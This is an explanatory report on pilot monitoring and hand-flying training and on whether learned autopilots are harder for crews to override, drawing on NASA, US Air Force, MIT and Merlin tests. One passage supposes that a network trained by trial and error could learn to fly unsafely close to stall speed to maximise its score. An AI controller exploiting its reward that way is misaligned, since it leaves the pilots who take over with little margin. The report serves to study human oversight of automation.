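For years US regulators could not tell whether their advice on monitoring and hand flying had any effect. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) examined training at nine randomly selected airlines. Only five of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned pilot monitoring. Eight airlines covered monitoring in lessons on teamwork, which gave little guidance on how to divide attention between competing tasks. FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to assess monitoring except by listening for callouts.

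The FAA had encouraged more hand flying in a 2013 safety alert, but it had not checked whether pilots were doing more of it. The agency estimated that crews used automation 90% of the time in flight. Auditors at the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General made two recommendations, and the FAA accepted one fully and the other in part.

The FAA has since published more detailed advice, beginning with *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). The audit is a decade old and does not describe current training. Even a new count of training plans or circulars would not show whether crews monitor better.

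### How much to fly by hand

FAA Advisory Circular 120-123 recommends that airlines permit and encourage hand flying, at least periodically for entire departures and arrivals and potentially for whole flights. Pilots should practise with different combinations of autopilot, autothrottle and flight director. The captain decides when hand flying is appropriate, considering the weather, traffic, time of day, crew experience and condition of the aircraft. The FAA discourages blanket rules, such as never hand flying at night, and monthly quotas that lack scientific support, which suggests that nobody has established how much practice is enough.

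There is a good case against more hand flying on demanding flights, because it takes attention that the pilot may need for traffic, weather or a fault, and gives the other pilot more to monitor. A tired crew in crowded airspace would be taking on extra work for a later benefit that is uncertain. There is also little room for error above 29,000 ft, where aircraft may pass with only 1,000 ft between them vertically and airlines require the autopilot. A 300 ft deviation would use up nearly a third of that separation.

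These objections apply much less to a rested crew on a clear day at a quiet airport. If a policy bans hand flying on all flights because it is unwise on some, pilots may have to fly by hand for the first time in months when the automation fails, possibly in bad weather.

Simulators allow practice without that risk. But Advani, whose airline survey Halldale reported, argues that they are forgiving and do not reproduce real weather, fatigue and surprise. Only 17% of the surveyed airlines confined manual-flying training to simulators.

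The FAA recommends that pilots practise exercises such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control. This tests planning, which steering only the last few miles with the aircraft already set up for landing would not. Casner and colleagues found that pilots had kept their hand-eye skills better than their ability to navigate, which supports the longer exercise.

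The FAA also wants pilots to continue a runaway-trim exercise until landing. An exercise that ended when pilots used the cutout switches would not prepare them for what the Ethiopian 302 crew faced after that step.

### Upset training

US airline pilots must practise recovering from stalls and from extreme pitch or bank. They must also practise flying by hand without reliable airspeed, the situation the Air France 447 crew faced. This training can prepare pilots for recoveries they could never safely practise with passengers aboard. But it mainly covers what to do after monitoring has failed, and a pilot who misreads the situation may apply the wrong recovery. Advani calls the training only a partial solution, and says airlines need it partly because of poor manual flying.

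Leonidov's *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* proposes combining upset training with regular hand flying on suitable airline flights, and offers mathematical models of how skills fade. The programme is reasonable, but showing that it works would require a trial comparing pilots who follow it with pilots who don't.

### From better detection to fewer accidents

A measure can do very well in a simulator and still prevent few accidents. Suppose a vibrating cue cuts the share of mode changes that pilots miss from 35% to 5%, a fall of 86%. If unnoticed mode changes contribute to one accident in ten, and half of those crews would have recovered had they noticed, the cue prevents about 4% of accidents:

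0.10 × 0.86 × 0.5 ≈ 0.04

The figures are invented, but the last factor can easily be small. Most pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment noticed the lagging altimeter and left their assigned altitude anyway.

The ranking below reflects strength of evidence, not size of benefit. None of the experiments it is based on measured accidents.

| Rank | Measure | Evidence that it improves detection or decisions | Evidence on accidents |
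| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Returning tasks to people at intervals | Controlled experiments in several fields, with a modest average benefit | None from airline flying |
| 2 | Touch cues for mode changes | A large benefit in a simulator with 21 instructors | None |
| 3 | Peripheral visual cues | A smaller benefit, weaker on busy displays | None |
| 4 | Decision aids that avoid plain recommendations | Suggestive results from eight pilots per design | None |
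| 5 | Warnings before the autopilot reaches its limit | Reconstruction of accidents | Indirect, from terrain warnings |
| 6 | Monitoring procedures, hand-flying policies and upset training | Mostly expert judgement and airline experience | Accidents show the need but not the effect |

Airlines use the measures at the bottom most often, partly because they can change a procedure without redesigning a cockpit. They could test a new policy by introducing it at some bases before others and comparing flight data, such as how long crews take to correct an unexpected mode change.

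## Why a learned autopilot could be harder to override

Pilots can easily monitor altitude hold because its rule is simple enough to remember. A learned autopilot follows no written rule, so critics expect pilots to be slower to catch its mistakes.

A fair test of whether a learned autopilot is harder to override would compare it with one whose control laws engineers wrote, where both do the same job and have the same displays and disconnect button. The learned one is harder to override if crews regain control later, or less often, when both make an equally serious error. It might still cause fewer accidents if it made such errors less often.

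People who say a learned autopilot could be harder to override often mean, more broadly, that learning will let manufacturers automate more of the pilot's work and leave pilots worse at taking over. That may well happen, but a large enough set of written rules could have the same effect.

To override an autopilot, a crew has to notice the error, understand it well enough to choose a response, decide to intervene and recover the aircraft. The disconnect button can work equally well on a learned autopilot as on a rule-based one. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a flight-test setup in which a safety pilot can take over from a network at any time. The pilot's command goes through a separate monitor to a selector, bypassing the network.

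The controls a pilot has after disconnecting a neural network depend on which system the network was part of. If it replaced the autopilot, the pilot gets the ordinary flight controls back. On NASA's NF-15B, a modified fighter, the network instead adjusted the flight controls. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes three ways the pilots could disengage the experimental system. But a pilot who did so after a real failure would also lose the network's corrections.

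### Noticing the error

A network produces a command for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Written formulas do too. For example, the altitude-hold law with a gain of 0.02 degrees per foot would command 20 degrees nose up if a pilot engaged it in level flight 1,000 ft below the target. But an engineer can calculate that in advance and add a limit or a separate climb mode.

Suppose engineers train a network on a captain's corrections of altitude errors up to 200 ft. At an error of 1,000 ft, it might command 4 degrees nose up, 20 degrees nose up or even nose down, and the engineers would have to run it to find out. They can easily check one case, but 20 inputs with ten possible values each make 10²⁰ combinations, which is too many to test. A bad command reaches the elevator in the same form as a good one, so nothing in the cockpit shows that the network is extrapolating.

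Most of the evidence for such failures comes from computer vision in cars. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes how researchers put four stickers on a stop sign and caused a vision system to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Snow on lane markings also caused problems. These examples are several years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. They are most relevant to an autopilot that finds the runway with a camera. An autopilot that uses only airspeed, attitude and altitude has far fewer inputs that could surprise its designers, although Qantas Flight 72 showed that rule-based software can also act on false data.

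A learned controller may also compensate for a fault so smoothly that the pilot does not notice it. The NF-15B gives a measured example of compensation. NASA simulated a failure by freezing the left stabilator, one of a pair of tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll, 4 degrees from its normal position. The other surfaces made up for it, as Bomben and colleagues recorded:

| Surface | Before the failure | After the failure |
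| --- | --- | --- |
| Left stabilator | 3.3° | −0.7° (frozen) |
| Right stabilator | 3.4° | 6.4° |
| Left aileron | 0.1° | 5.9° |
| Right aileron | 0.5° | −5.2° |

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, reports that after the initial jolt, the aircraft responded to small stick movements in practically the same way whether the stabilator had frozen at its normal position or 2 or 4 degrees from it. But the larger failures left the working surfaces closer to their limits, so a full-stick roll was more likely to use up their remaining travel. A pilot making gentle corrections could not have felt that the surfaces had less travel left.

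However, the NF-15B's conventional integral terms also rebalanced the aircraft, with or without the network, and the autopilot on China Airlines 006 masked the effects of a failed engine without any learning. A learned controller would make this problem worse only if it could compensate for more kinds of fault, or for longer, which is what its designers want it to do.

Autopilots could show pilots how much control is left. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) calls this margin the "capacity for maneuver" and uses it to decide when to hand over control, although it tested this in simulations with a mathematical model of a pilot. In *Adaptive Controller Adaptation Time and Available Control Authority Effects on Piloting*, Trujillo and Gregory (2013) gave people displays showing how much of the safe flight envelope a manoeuvre was using. Altitude errors and mental demand increased,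 but the researchers thought that better awareness might justify this.

### Understanding what it is doing

A single network trained to fly the whole approach may contain nothing that corresponds to "altitude capture" or "vertical speed", and so have no mode to display. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) lists as an advantage that networks can learn how a system behaves without prior knowledge of it. But this also means that no engineer has written down the logic for a pilot to study.

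Designers can still use modes in a learned autopilot. For example, they can put a network inside altitude hold and keep the label. Baomar and Bentley used separate networks for different controls, so a learned system can have distinct parts. The pilot would then know from the label where the aircraft was going, though not exactly how it would get there.

Pilots may not need to know much about how an autopilot works internally. In *Enough Fluff*, an FAA paper, Kaliardos (2022) argues that most of what happens inside automation is irrelevant to its operator, just as people judge a phone's speech recognition by its speed and accuracy without knowing whether it uses AI. He makes an exception for explainability, because machine learning can limit the information an operator can get about the reasons for a system's decisions.

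This hardly matters for altitude hold, which a pilot can check against the altimeter. But if an autopilot leaves the planned route without a command, the pilot needs to know whether it is avoiding a storm or malfunctioning to decide whether to override it.

Showing pilots an automated system's reasoning can also make their work harder. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do four computer tasks at once, with automation that could take over some of the work. In half the sessions, the display showed the automation's state and reasoning. This increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next. They did best when the display left out the reasoning and they could choose when to hand over a task.

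These results are evidence against giving pilots a lot of explanations in the cockpit. They are weaker evidence about the effects of opacity during a failure, because the experiment measured workload, awareness and trust during handoffs and did not test whether pilots could diagnose a faulty autopilot.

### Deciding to intervene

An autopilot that can do more leaves pilots with less practice, as Bainbridge argued long before learned autopilots existed. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026) describes a test flight in a small Cessna fitted with the Merlin Pilot, a system from the startup Merlin Labs. The system responded by radio to instructions from a mock air traffic controller and turned to a new course when the test pilot said "Authorize". If a system like this handled most flights, pilots would get less practice at radio work and planning as well as hand flying.

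The evidence that pilots lose skills they don't use comes from rule-based automation, such as the 747 pilots who had trouble navigating without their flight management computer. It supports the broader claim that automating more work erodes pilots' skills, but does not show that a learned autopilot would make the loss worse.

Another possible cause is specific to autopilots that find their own solutions. Pilots often discover an error because the aircraft does something they did not expect. If a learned autopilot regularly makes unexpected manoeuvres that turn out well, a surprise becomes weaker evidence of a fault. The figures below are invented:

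| | Rule-based autopilot | Learned autopilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprising errors per 1,000 flights | 1 | 1 |
| Surprising but correct actions per 1,000 flights | 1 | 20 |
| Share of surprises that are errors | 1 in 2 | 1 in 21 |

A pilot who waits to see what happens with the learned autopilot will be right to wait 20 times out of 21, and will override it too late the other time.

Designers can reduce this problem by limiting the system to manoeuvres that pilots recognise. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe a collision-avoidance system on the F-16 fighter that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It always rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, so the pilot knows at once what is happening. The system contains no machine learning and had saved 13 pilots by the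 time they wrote. But one pilot in an earlier study thought a single mistake would lead pilots to switch it off. Pilots might therefore override an unpredictable autopilot too often (disuse).

### Recovering the aircraft

A pilot who disconnects the autopilot takes over at the aircraft's current speed, attitude and control positions. A network trained to copy a captain will probably keep these close to what a captain would choose, but one trained by trial and error will fly in whatever way scores best. If the score rewards saving fuel and penalises only a stall, the network may learn to fly closer to stall speed than any airline pilot would accept. It can fly this way for hours without stalling, but a pilot who takes over has little room for error.

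In the NF-15B project, the simulated failures and the corrections for them produced unusual combinations of control positions that could put high loads on parts of the structure. Engineers therefore limited the tests to conditions where the predicted load stayed within 70% of the design limit.

A handover can also come at a bad time. A safety monitor on the NF-15B disengaged the research system if the network's commands kept changing too quickly. Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, reported in a presentation that the only safety disengagements had followed very aggressive pilot inputs. A pilot is likely to make such inputs in an emergency, and could then lose the network's help in the middle of a manoeuvre.

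Rule-based systems can also hand over an aircraft in a poor state, as the autopilot at Nagoya and MCAS on the 737 MAX did. Learning adds new ways to reach such a state, but designers can limit how far either kind of system can move the controls.

### When the model keeps learning in flight

Most of the arguments so far apply to a fixed model, whose training ends before the flight. Given the same inputs and starting state, it will normally produce the same command, so engineers can reproduce an error on the ground and instructors can show it to crews in a simulator. After enough flights, pilots may learn how the system tends to behave, even if nobody can fully explain why.

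A model that keeps learning can change between one manoeuvre and the next. The NF-15B's network could adjust its weights 80 times a second. The pilot also adapted. When the frozen stabilator made the aircraft roll as well as pitch, he or she unconsciously began moving the stick diagonally to compensate, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes thought this could affect how the network adjusted itself. NASA's *Adaptive Controller Effects on Pilot Behavior* attributes unpredicted interactions in such flights to the pilot and the software adapting at the same time.

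NASA flights in a modified F-18 show how quickly software that adjusts itself in flight can go wrong. The software was much simpler than a neural network, with only one or two adjustable settings that mattered in pitch and in roll. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues describe one case in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*. A pilot was flying in formation while the system simulated a failure that reduced the aircraft's natural resistance to rolling, and the software had found the setting that cancelled the failure. Then the other aircraft's wake lifted one wing more than the other, and the resulting error drove the setting towards zero, which brought the failure back. About two seconds later the setting had reached the opposite of its correct value, which doubled the failure's effect. The aircraft began a severe rolling oscillation as the pilot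 tried to control it.

A pilot cannot learn to predict a system that changes this much in two seconds. Adaptation generally helped the F-18 pilots track their targets after a failure, but both pilots who flew with reduced pitch damping complained that the aircraft was unpredictable. This is the best aviation evidence for the claim, but it doesn't apply to a fixed model, which would not have changed its settings in response to the wake.

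### A 26-second time budget

A slower response matters more when less time is available. Suppose an aircraft on autopilot begins to drift away from the runway at 300 ft above the ground while descending at 700 ft/min, a normal rate for an approach. It will reach the ground in about 26 seconds (300 ÷ 700 × 60).

In an invented example, one crew recognises the error in 5 seconds and another in 15. Both then need 10 seconds to decide, disconnect the autopilot and stop the descent.

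| | Quick recognition | Slow recognition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time until the ground | 25.7 s | 25.7 s |
| Time to recognise the error | 5 s | 15 s |
| Time to decide and recover | 10 s | 10 s |
| Time left | 10.7 s | 0.7 s |
| Height left | 125 ft | 8 ft |

The slower crew would hit the ground if it took one more second to respond. The calculation is slightly pessimistic because it assumes the aircraft keeps descending at the full rate until the recovery is complete. But if the error also doubled the rate of descent, only 13 seconds would remain, and neither crew would recover in time.

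At 3,000 ft, both crews would have almost four minutes to spare. A modest delay in recognising errors is therefore dangerous mainly near the ground or during a sudden upset, so a learned autopilot used only in cruise would pose less of this risk than one used for landing.

A delay of 15 seconds is plausible, since the crew of Turkish 1951 went about 24 seconds without closely watching the speed. But their autopilot was rule-based, and the table does not show that a learned autopilot would move a crew from the first column to the second. Realistic response times are hard to establish for any system. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) made pilot response time one of the twelve topics of its recommendations after the 737 MAX crashes.

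### Which premises have aviation evidence

| Proposed cause | Main evidence | From learned or adaptive flight control? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No named modes | Mode confusion with rule-based autopilots | No |
| Confident commands on unfamiliar inputs | Computer vision in cars | No |
| Compensation that hides a fault | NF-15B flights and China Airlines 006 | Partly, but conventional controls do it too |
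| Less practice for pilots | Simulator tests of pilots used to rule-based automation | No |
| Surprises that are usually harmless | Reasoning only | No |
| An unusual state at handover | Control positions and load limits on the NF-15B | Partly |
| Behaviour that changes in flight | NF-15B and F-18 flights | Yes, with two or three test pilots each |

Experience with autopilots is often used to draw lessons about AI. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) uses China Airlines 006 and other aviation experience to warn about overreliance on AI assistants. The warning is sensible, but citing it as evidence about learned autopilots would be circular, because the aviation experience came from rule-based ones. Research on AI advisers is also only indirectly relevant. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues,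 2025) covers decision aids for air traffic control and maintenance, where a person normally has to act on the advice before it has any effect.

### The opposing case

Kaliardos objects to treating old problems as new ones. He took a report's list of what people need from AI systems, such as being able to predict them and control them in time, and replaced "AI" with a blank. The word "automation" fits just as well. This shows that pilots need the same things from AI as from other automation, but not that AI can provide them as easily. His argument also assumes that the model stops learning before it enters service.

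Rule-based autopilots have also done poorly on some of these points. After the Nagoya crash, the FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) concluded that breakdowns between crews and automation were not confined to one aircraft type, manufacturer or airline. Abbott (2020) adds in an FAA presentation, *Human Factors and Automation Interaction*, that sometimes "the issue is complexity, not automation". A network with one narrow job, such as holding altitude within fixed limits, could be easier to supervise than a rule-based autopilot with 25 modes. Engineers could also add a separate monitor that switches the network off near those limits.

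A learned autopilot might also spare pilots some of the hardest takeovers. On Air France 447, a system trained to fly on pitch, thrust and other measurements might have held the aircraft level until the airspeed probes cleared. Mykel Kochenderfer, who researches autonomous systems and aviation safety at Stanford University, told CNN that today's cockpit automation has a narrow scope and that newer AI-assisted systems can handle a wider range of unexpected situations. He called the approach promising for safety but said the industry still had "a long way to go" to harden the technology and establish trust.

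A more reliable autopilot would still disconnect in situations it could not handle, and pilots would by then have had even less practice at taking over. As with any improvement in reliability, the system would have to prevent enough takeovers to make up for the lost practice.

Some learned systems can warn the pilot before they fail, while a simple altitude-hold law offers no comparable warning. Engineers might train five networks separately and compare their commands. If all five command between 0.9 and 1.2 degrees nose up, the situation probably resembles the training data. If the commands range from 2 degrees nose down to 6 degrees nose up, the system can alert the crew while the aircraft is still under control. But networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, much as two frozen sensors outvoted the correct one on the Lufthansa A321.

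The Air Line Pilots Association, the main US pilots' union, accepts that new technology can improve safety but not that it can replace pilots. Its president, Jason Ambrosi, told CNN that the most important safety feature on any airline flight will always be two well-trained, rested pilots. The union has an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit, just as Merlin has an interest in selling its system. Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, said that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents. Kaliardos had already criticised using that figure to argue for automation, because automation brings new kinds of error and the figure leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent.

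George also said that pilotless passenger flights are still far away and that Merlin wants to put AI alongside human pilots. Those pilots would still have to recognise when the system was wrong and take over.

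## Tests of learned flight controllers in simulators and aircraft

Neural networks have landed a simulated airliner in a crosswind that made its standard autopilot disengage, and have flown a fighter in mock dogfights against a human pilot. Developers have published a fair amount about how well these systems fly, but they seem to have published nothing on how quickly a pilot notices when the system makes a mistake and takes over.

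| System | What it learned | What stayed conventional | Who could take over | Published takeover data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligent Autopilot System, in a simulated Boeing 787 | Moving the control surfaces, throttle and flaps | Choosing the flight phase, route and targets | Nobody tried | None |
| X-62A, a modified F-16 | Manoeuvring against another aircraft or a missile | Probably the control laws that move the surfaces | Test pilots on board | No response times |
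| Air-Guardian, in simulation and on a small drone | Steering from camera images | The rule for sharing control | The system, from the pilot | None on pilots taking control back |
| Merlin Pilot, in a Cessna Caravan | Understanding air traffic control | Probably the flight controls | A test pilot on board | None |

### A simulated 787 in extreme wind

Baomar and Bentley trained their Intelligent Autopilot System on a single flight from London Heathrow to Birmingham in the X-Plane simulator. The captain took off by hand, then used the simulated aircraft's own autopilot until about 1,500 ft on the approach. The networks that hold altitude and climb rate therefore learned largely from a rule-based autopilot.

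Many of the networks work in pairs, like the nested loops of a conventional autopilot. On final approach, one network takes the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline and outputs a target bank angle. A second network compares that target with the current bank angle and outputs an aileron command. A hand-written program decides which networks are active and can set their targets. This design may explain how a system that learned from one calm flight could cope with a storm, since a gust reaches the networks only as an error to correct.

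In the hardest test, a 50-knot wind blew straight across the runway, with gusts up to 70 knots and strong turbulence. The system stayed within 0.05 degrees of the centreline on all ten approaches, while an earlier version had managed four out of ten. The standard autopilot disengaged every time.

Baomar and Bentley then reduced the turbulence and turned the wind by 90 degrees, which would make it blow roughly along the runway, although its direction still shifted. The standard autopilot could now land, but it often strayed outside the 0.05-degree band:

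| Attempts that stayed within the band | Learned system | Standard autopilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the air | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| On the runway | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The difference is large, but an aircraft can leave the band without crashing. At a distance of 10,000 ft, 0.05 degrees is only about 9 ft to one side. The standard autopilot came with the simulated aircraft, and a real 787's might do better. Twenty successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at which such a run would still happen about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

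The standard autopilot was arguably better on the glidepath because it held a steadier angle. Its standard deviation was 0.14 degrees, compared with about 0.26 for the learned system. Three nautical miles from touchdown, those deviations are equivalent to about 45 ft and 84 ft of height. Baomar and Bentley favour the learned system because its average angle was 3.03 degrees, closer to the target of 3 than the standard autopilot's 2.93. In the climb and descent tests, the learned system's average was also closer to the target at all six rates, but it fluctuated more at five of them.

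Baomar and Bentley had used separate networks partly to avoid the opacity of deep learning, and this helped them diagnose these fluctuations. The aircraft oscillated only when the elevator trim was controlled by one network that had learned to hold both altitude and climb rate, so they suggested using a separate network for each task. The problem would have been harder to locate in a single large network. But they made this diagnosis by studying charts after the flights, which a pilot can't do during an approach.

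The captain who flew the demonstration rated the system "intermediate" by human standards and said it needed training on more malfunctions. He gave 38 knots as an example of a crosswind limit for human pilots, so a real crew would normally not attempt the 50-knot landing.

Nobody tested a pilot takeover during these landings, and it could have been very hard. At the demonstration's landing speed of 150 knots, an aircraft has to point about 19 degrees into a 50-knot crosswind to track the runway. A pilot who disconnected the system just before touchdown would have to straighten the aircraft within seconds, in wind beyond the limit for human pilots. It is unhelpful in one way that the standard autopilot disengages, but the crew can at least see from this that conditions are beyond the autopilot's limits.

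Baomar told Kelvey, a writer for Aerospace America, that development was continuing but that confidentiality agreements prevented him from giving details.

### Learned agents in a fighter

The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 whose computers can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Learned agents began flying it in December 2022, at first against simulated opponents. A programme official quoted by ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, said the flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations.

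*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation of the X-62A in which a network trained by trial and error issued commands such as a throttle position, and separate software changed them when necessary to keep the aircraft safe. If the agents on the real aircraft work the same way, they choose the manoeuvre, and conventional control laws move the control surfaces.

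In 2023 the agents fought mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's release *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the team started with defensive manoeuvres before allowing nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot could not wait for a mistake to become obvious, and would have had to know beforehand what the agent was supposed to do.

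The laboratory called this the first use of machine learning in flight-critical systems. Whether it was the first depends on the definition, because the neural network on NASA's NF-15B had adjusted the flight controls years earlier.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported in 2024 that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. It also said that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Changing software that fast is useful for research, but the 21 flights were therefore not repeated trials of one system. Frequent changes also make it harder for a pilot to learn how a system behaves. Officials withheld the agents' win-loss record on security grounds, according to a news story reposted on the blog Journal of Daily Pages.

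The tests were still quite artificial in 2025. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. In February 2026, according to Army Recognition, Lockheed Martin announced that an agent trained extensively in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the aircraft. Test pilots fly aboard the X-62A so they can disengage the agent if needed, according to The Aviationist (2026).

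In the latest published results, from April 2026, an agent used an infrared sensor to find and intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), a company statement, reports 27 intercepts in eight flights and describes the AI as reliable, but does not give the number of attempts. Even if every attempt succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

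Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that, in a parallel programme that month, the school put another developer's agent on the X-62A and tested stricter safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within set limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* tests of a safety filter on the same aircraft, but with a human pilot at the controls.

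Saab and the German company Helsing have flown a learned agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter. They announced three flights in mid-2025, each with a safety pilot on board. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft in long-range combat exercises and signalled to the pilot when to fire.

The people supervising these agents are unlike airline crews. A DefenseScoop (2026) photograph shows the school's director of research and the commander of a flight test squadron leaving for one of the April missions. Test crews know which manoeuvre comes next, and a safety pilot's main job is to watch for trouble. Airline pilots usually have other work to do, and in the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people were much worse at catching failures when they had other tasks.

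### Air-Guardian: sharing control with the pilot

*Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin et al., 2023) describes Air-Guardian, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed to take over from a distracted pilot. While the pilot flies, a neural network also produces steering commands from camera images. The system compares where the pilot is looking, which it can measure with an eye tracker, with the parts of the image that most affected the network's output. The pilot stays in control unless the two diverge, in which case the system intervenes.

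The researchers tested this with a simulated fixed-wing aircraft and a real quadrotor (a small drone with four rotors). They reported that the system made flights less risky and more likely to reach their targets. In some tests, a network trained to imitate pilots replaced the human, so those results do not show how a person would react to losing control.

A pilot who looks somewhere else may be distracted, or may have spotted another aircraft that the network missed. In the second case, the system would intervene even though the pilot had better information. Envelope protection can also overrule a pilot, but it acts near a stated limit that the pilot can learn. It is much harder for a pilot to know how closely their gaze matches a network's calculation.

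Blending the two commands can be unsafe even when either would be safe alone. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and the pilot commands a 10-degree bank to the right while the network commands a 10-degree bank to the left. An equal blend keeps the wings level and flies the aircraft into the obstacle. Giving one of them full control avoids this, but then the pilot needs a quick way to take control back. The published tests did not measure how well pilots could do that.

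### Learned vision and speech

Learned software can also supply information to an autopilot without controlling the aircraft. In late 2019 and early 2020, Airbus flew automatic take-offs and landings in a modified A350 with a safety crew aboard. According to Kelvey, image-recognition software located the runway through cameras, so the aircraft did not need the usual radio signals. Airbus had collected images for the software on hundreds of piloted flights. If such software misjudged the runway's position, a conventional autopilot would fly to the wrong place even if it was working correctly.

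The Merlin Pilot seems to use learning in a similar way, to understand speech. CNN reported that on the 2026 demonstration flight in a Cessna Caravan, the test pilot kept his hands off the controls for take-off, and the system flew the approach to touchdown in a slight crosswind. Merlin says it has made hundreds of test flights.

Technical evidence suggests that the Caravan's flight controls are conventional, although news coverage described the aircraft as flown by AI. *Civil & Military Certification Programs* (Trank, 2024), a presentation by Merlin's certification manager, lists "gain scheduling" among the autopilot's functions. This normally means that engineers specify how the gains change with conditions such as airspeed. The altitude-hold law, for example, might use 0.02 degrees per foot at one speed and 0.01 at a higher speed, where the elevator is more powerful. Merlin is also developing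 a version for the C-130J military transport, and the next phase of that work includes tuning the flight control laws, according to Airforce Technology's *Merlin wins $8.9m contract to advance USSOCOM C-130J autonomy project*. Merlin told investors in its *Prospectus Supplement No. 1* (2026) that its technology combines AI with "traditional high-assurance flight controls".

Merlin's certification work also separates flight control from communication. In August 2026, Merlin announced that New Zealand's aviation regulator had completed a third-stage review of the company's flight control computer and communication system. AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the regulator accepted the testing evidence for both, leaving one more stage before final compliance. Merlin (2026) says it also agreed with the regulator on what evidence it must provide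 about machine learning. AVweb's *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* reports that this agreement concerns the communication system.

*Certification of Disruptive Tech in NZ* (Pages, 2024) recommends starting with simple models that are fully trained before flight, and using them in functions that have less effect on safety. Pages is an engineer at a firm working on Merlin's certification.

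Merlin's chief executive has made broader claims. In a post for shareholders, *Physical AI and the Future of Flight*, George (2026) wrote that the system "understands the physics of flight" and that every flight adds training data that makes it smarter. The post did not specify which functions learn from the data. There is good public evidence of learning only for speech, although other functions may also have learned components.

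A mistake in interpreting speech can send an aircraft the wrong way even when the autopilot works correctly. A Merlin patent by Pust, Bondaryk and George (2024) describes a system that transcribes an air traffic controller's speech, extracts the command with a question-and-answer model, and can optionally use the result to control the aircraft. If the controller said "heading 210" and the system output 270, a conventional autopilot would turn accurately to 270 and the mode display would look normal.

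On the demonstration flight, the pilot had to say "Authorize" before a turn. This is a better safeguard than relying on the pilot to notice and override a wrong turn, but it works only if the pilot has also listened to the air traffic controller. After approving hundreds of correct turns, a pilot could easily approve a wrong one out of habit, much as the students in Skitka's experiment followed an aid's wrong advice. Merlin has apparently not published how often its system mishears instructions or how often its test pilots catch the errors.

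Merlin's chief technology officer, Tim Burns, described its approach as "co-pilot first, not an empty cockpit" in Runway Girl Network's *Merlin Labs sees incremental path to pilot-free passenger flights* (2026). But the cargo, medical and firefighting flights that Merlin wants to start with usually have only one pilot, so no second person would be there to notice a mistake that the pilot missed.

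The programme is behind the schedule Trank gave in 2024, when Merlin expected approval for the Caravan system by the end of 2025. AIN reported in August 2026 that Merlin had not said when it expected its first approval. Trank had also scheduled C-130J demonstration flights for the third quarter of 2025, but Merlin's latest order, in November 2026, only moves that programme toward ground testing and flight demonstrations (Ryan, 2026, *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program*).

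### Measuring a takeover

The tests of the 787 system and the X-62A are good evidence that networks can fly demanding manoeuvres in the conditions researchers chose. They provide little evidence about human override, partly because the pilot has nothing to correct on a flight without a serious error. To measure takeovers, researchers have to introduce errors on purpose, as test pilots do when they certify a conventional autopilot.

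Baomar and Bentley's system would be convenient for testing how crews respond to autopilot errors, since it runs in an ordinary flight simulator alongside a rule-based autopilot. Researchers could randomly assign airline crews to one of the two autopilots, make both drift away from the runway in the same way during an otherwise normal approach, and record how soon each crew responded and how far the aircraft strayed.

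The experiment would not have to be enormous. Suppose crews' response times have a standard deviation of 10 seconds. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5-second average difference at the usual significance level, the number of crews needed for each autopilot is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 ÷ 5)² ≈ 63

Sixteen crews per autopilot would be enough to detect a 10-second difference. Each crew could be tested with only one fully unexpected failure, because it would be on guard afterwards. Crews would also need many normal flights with the learned system first, or the experiment would measure their unfamiliarity with it.

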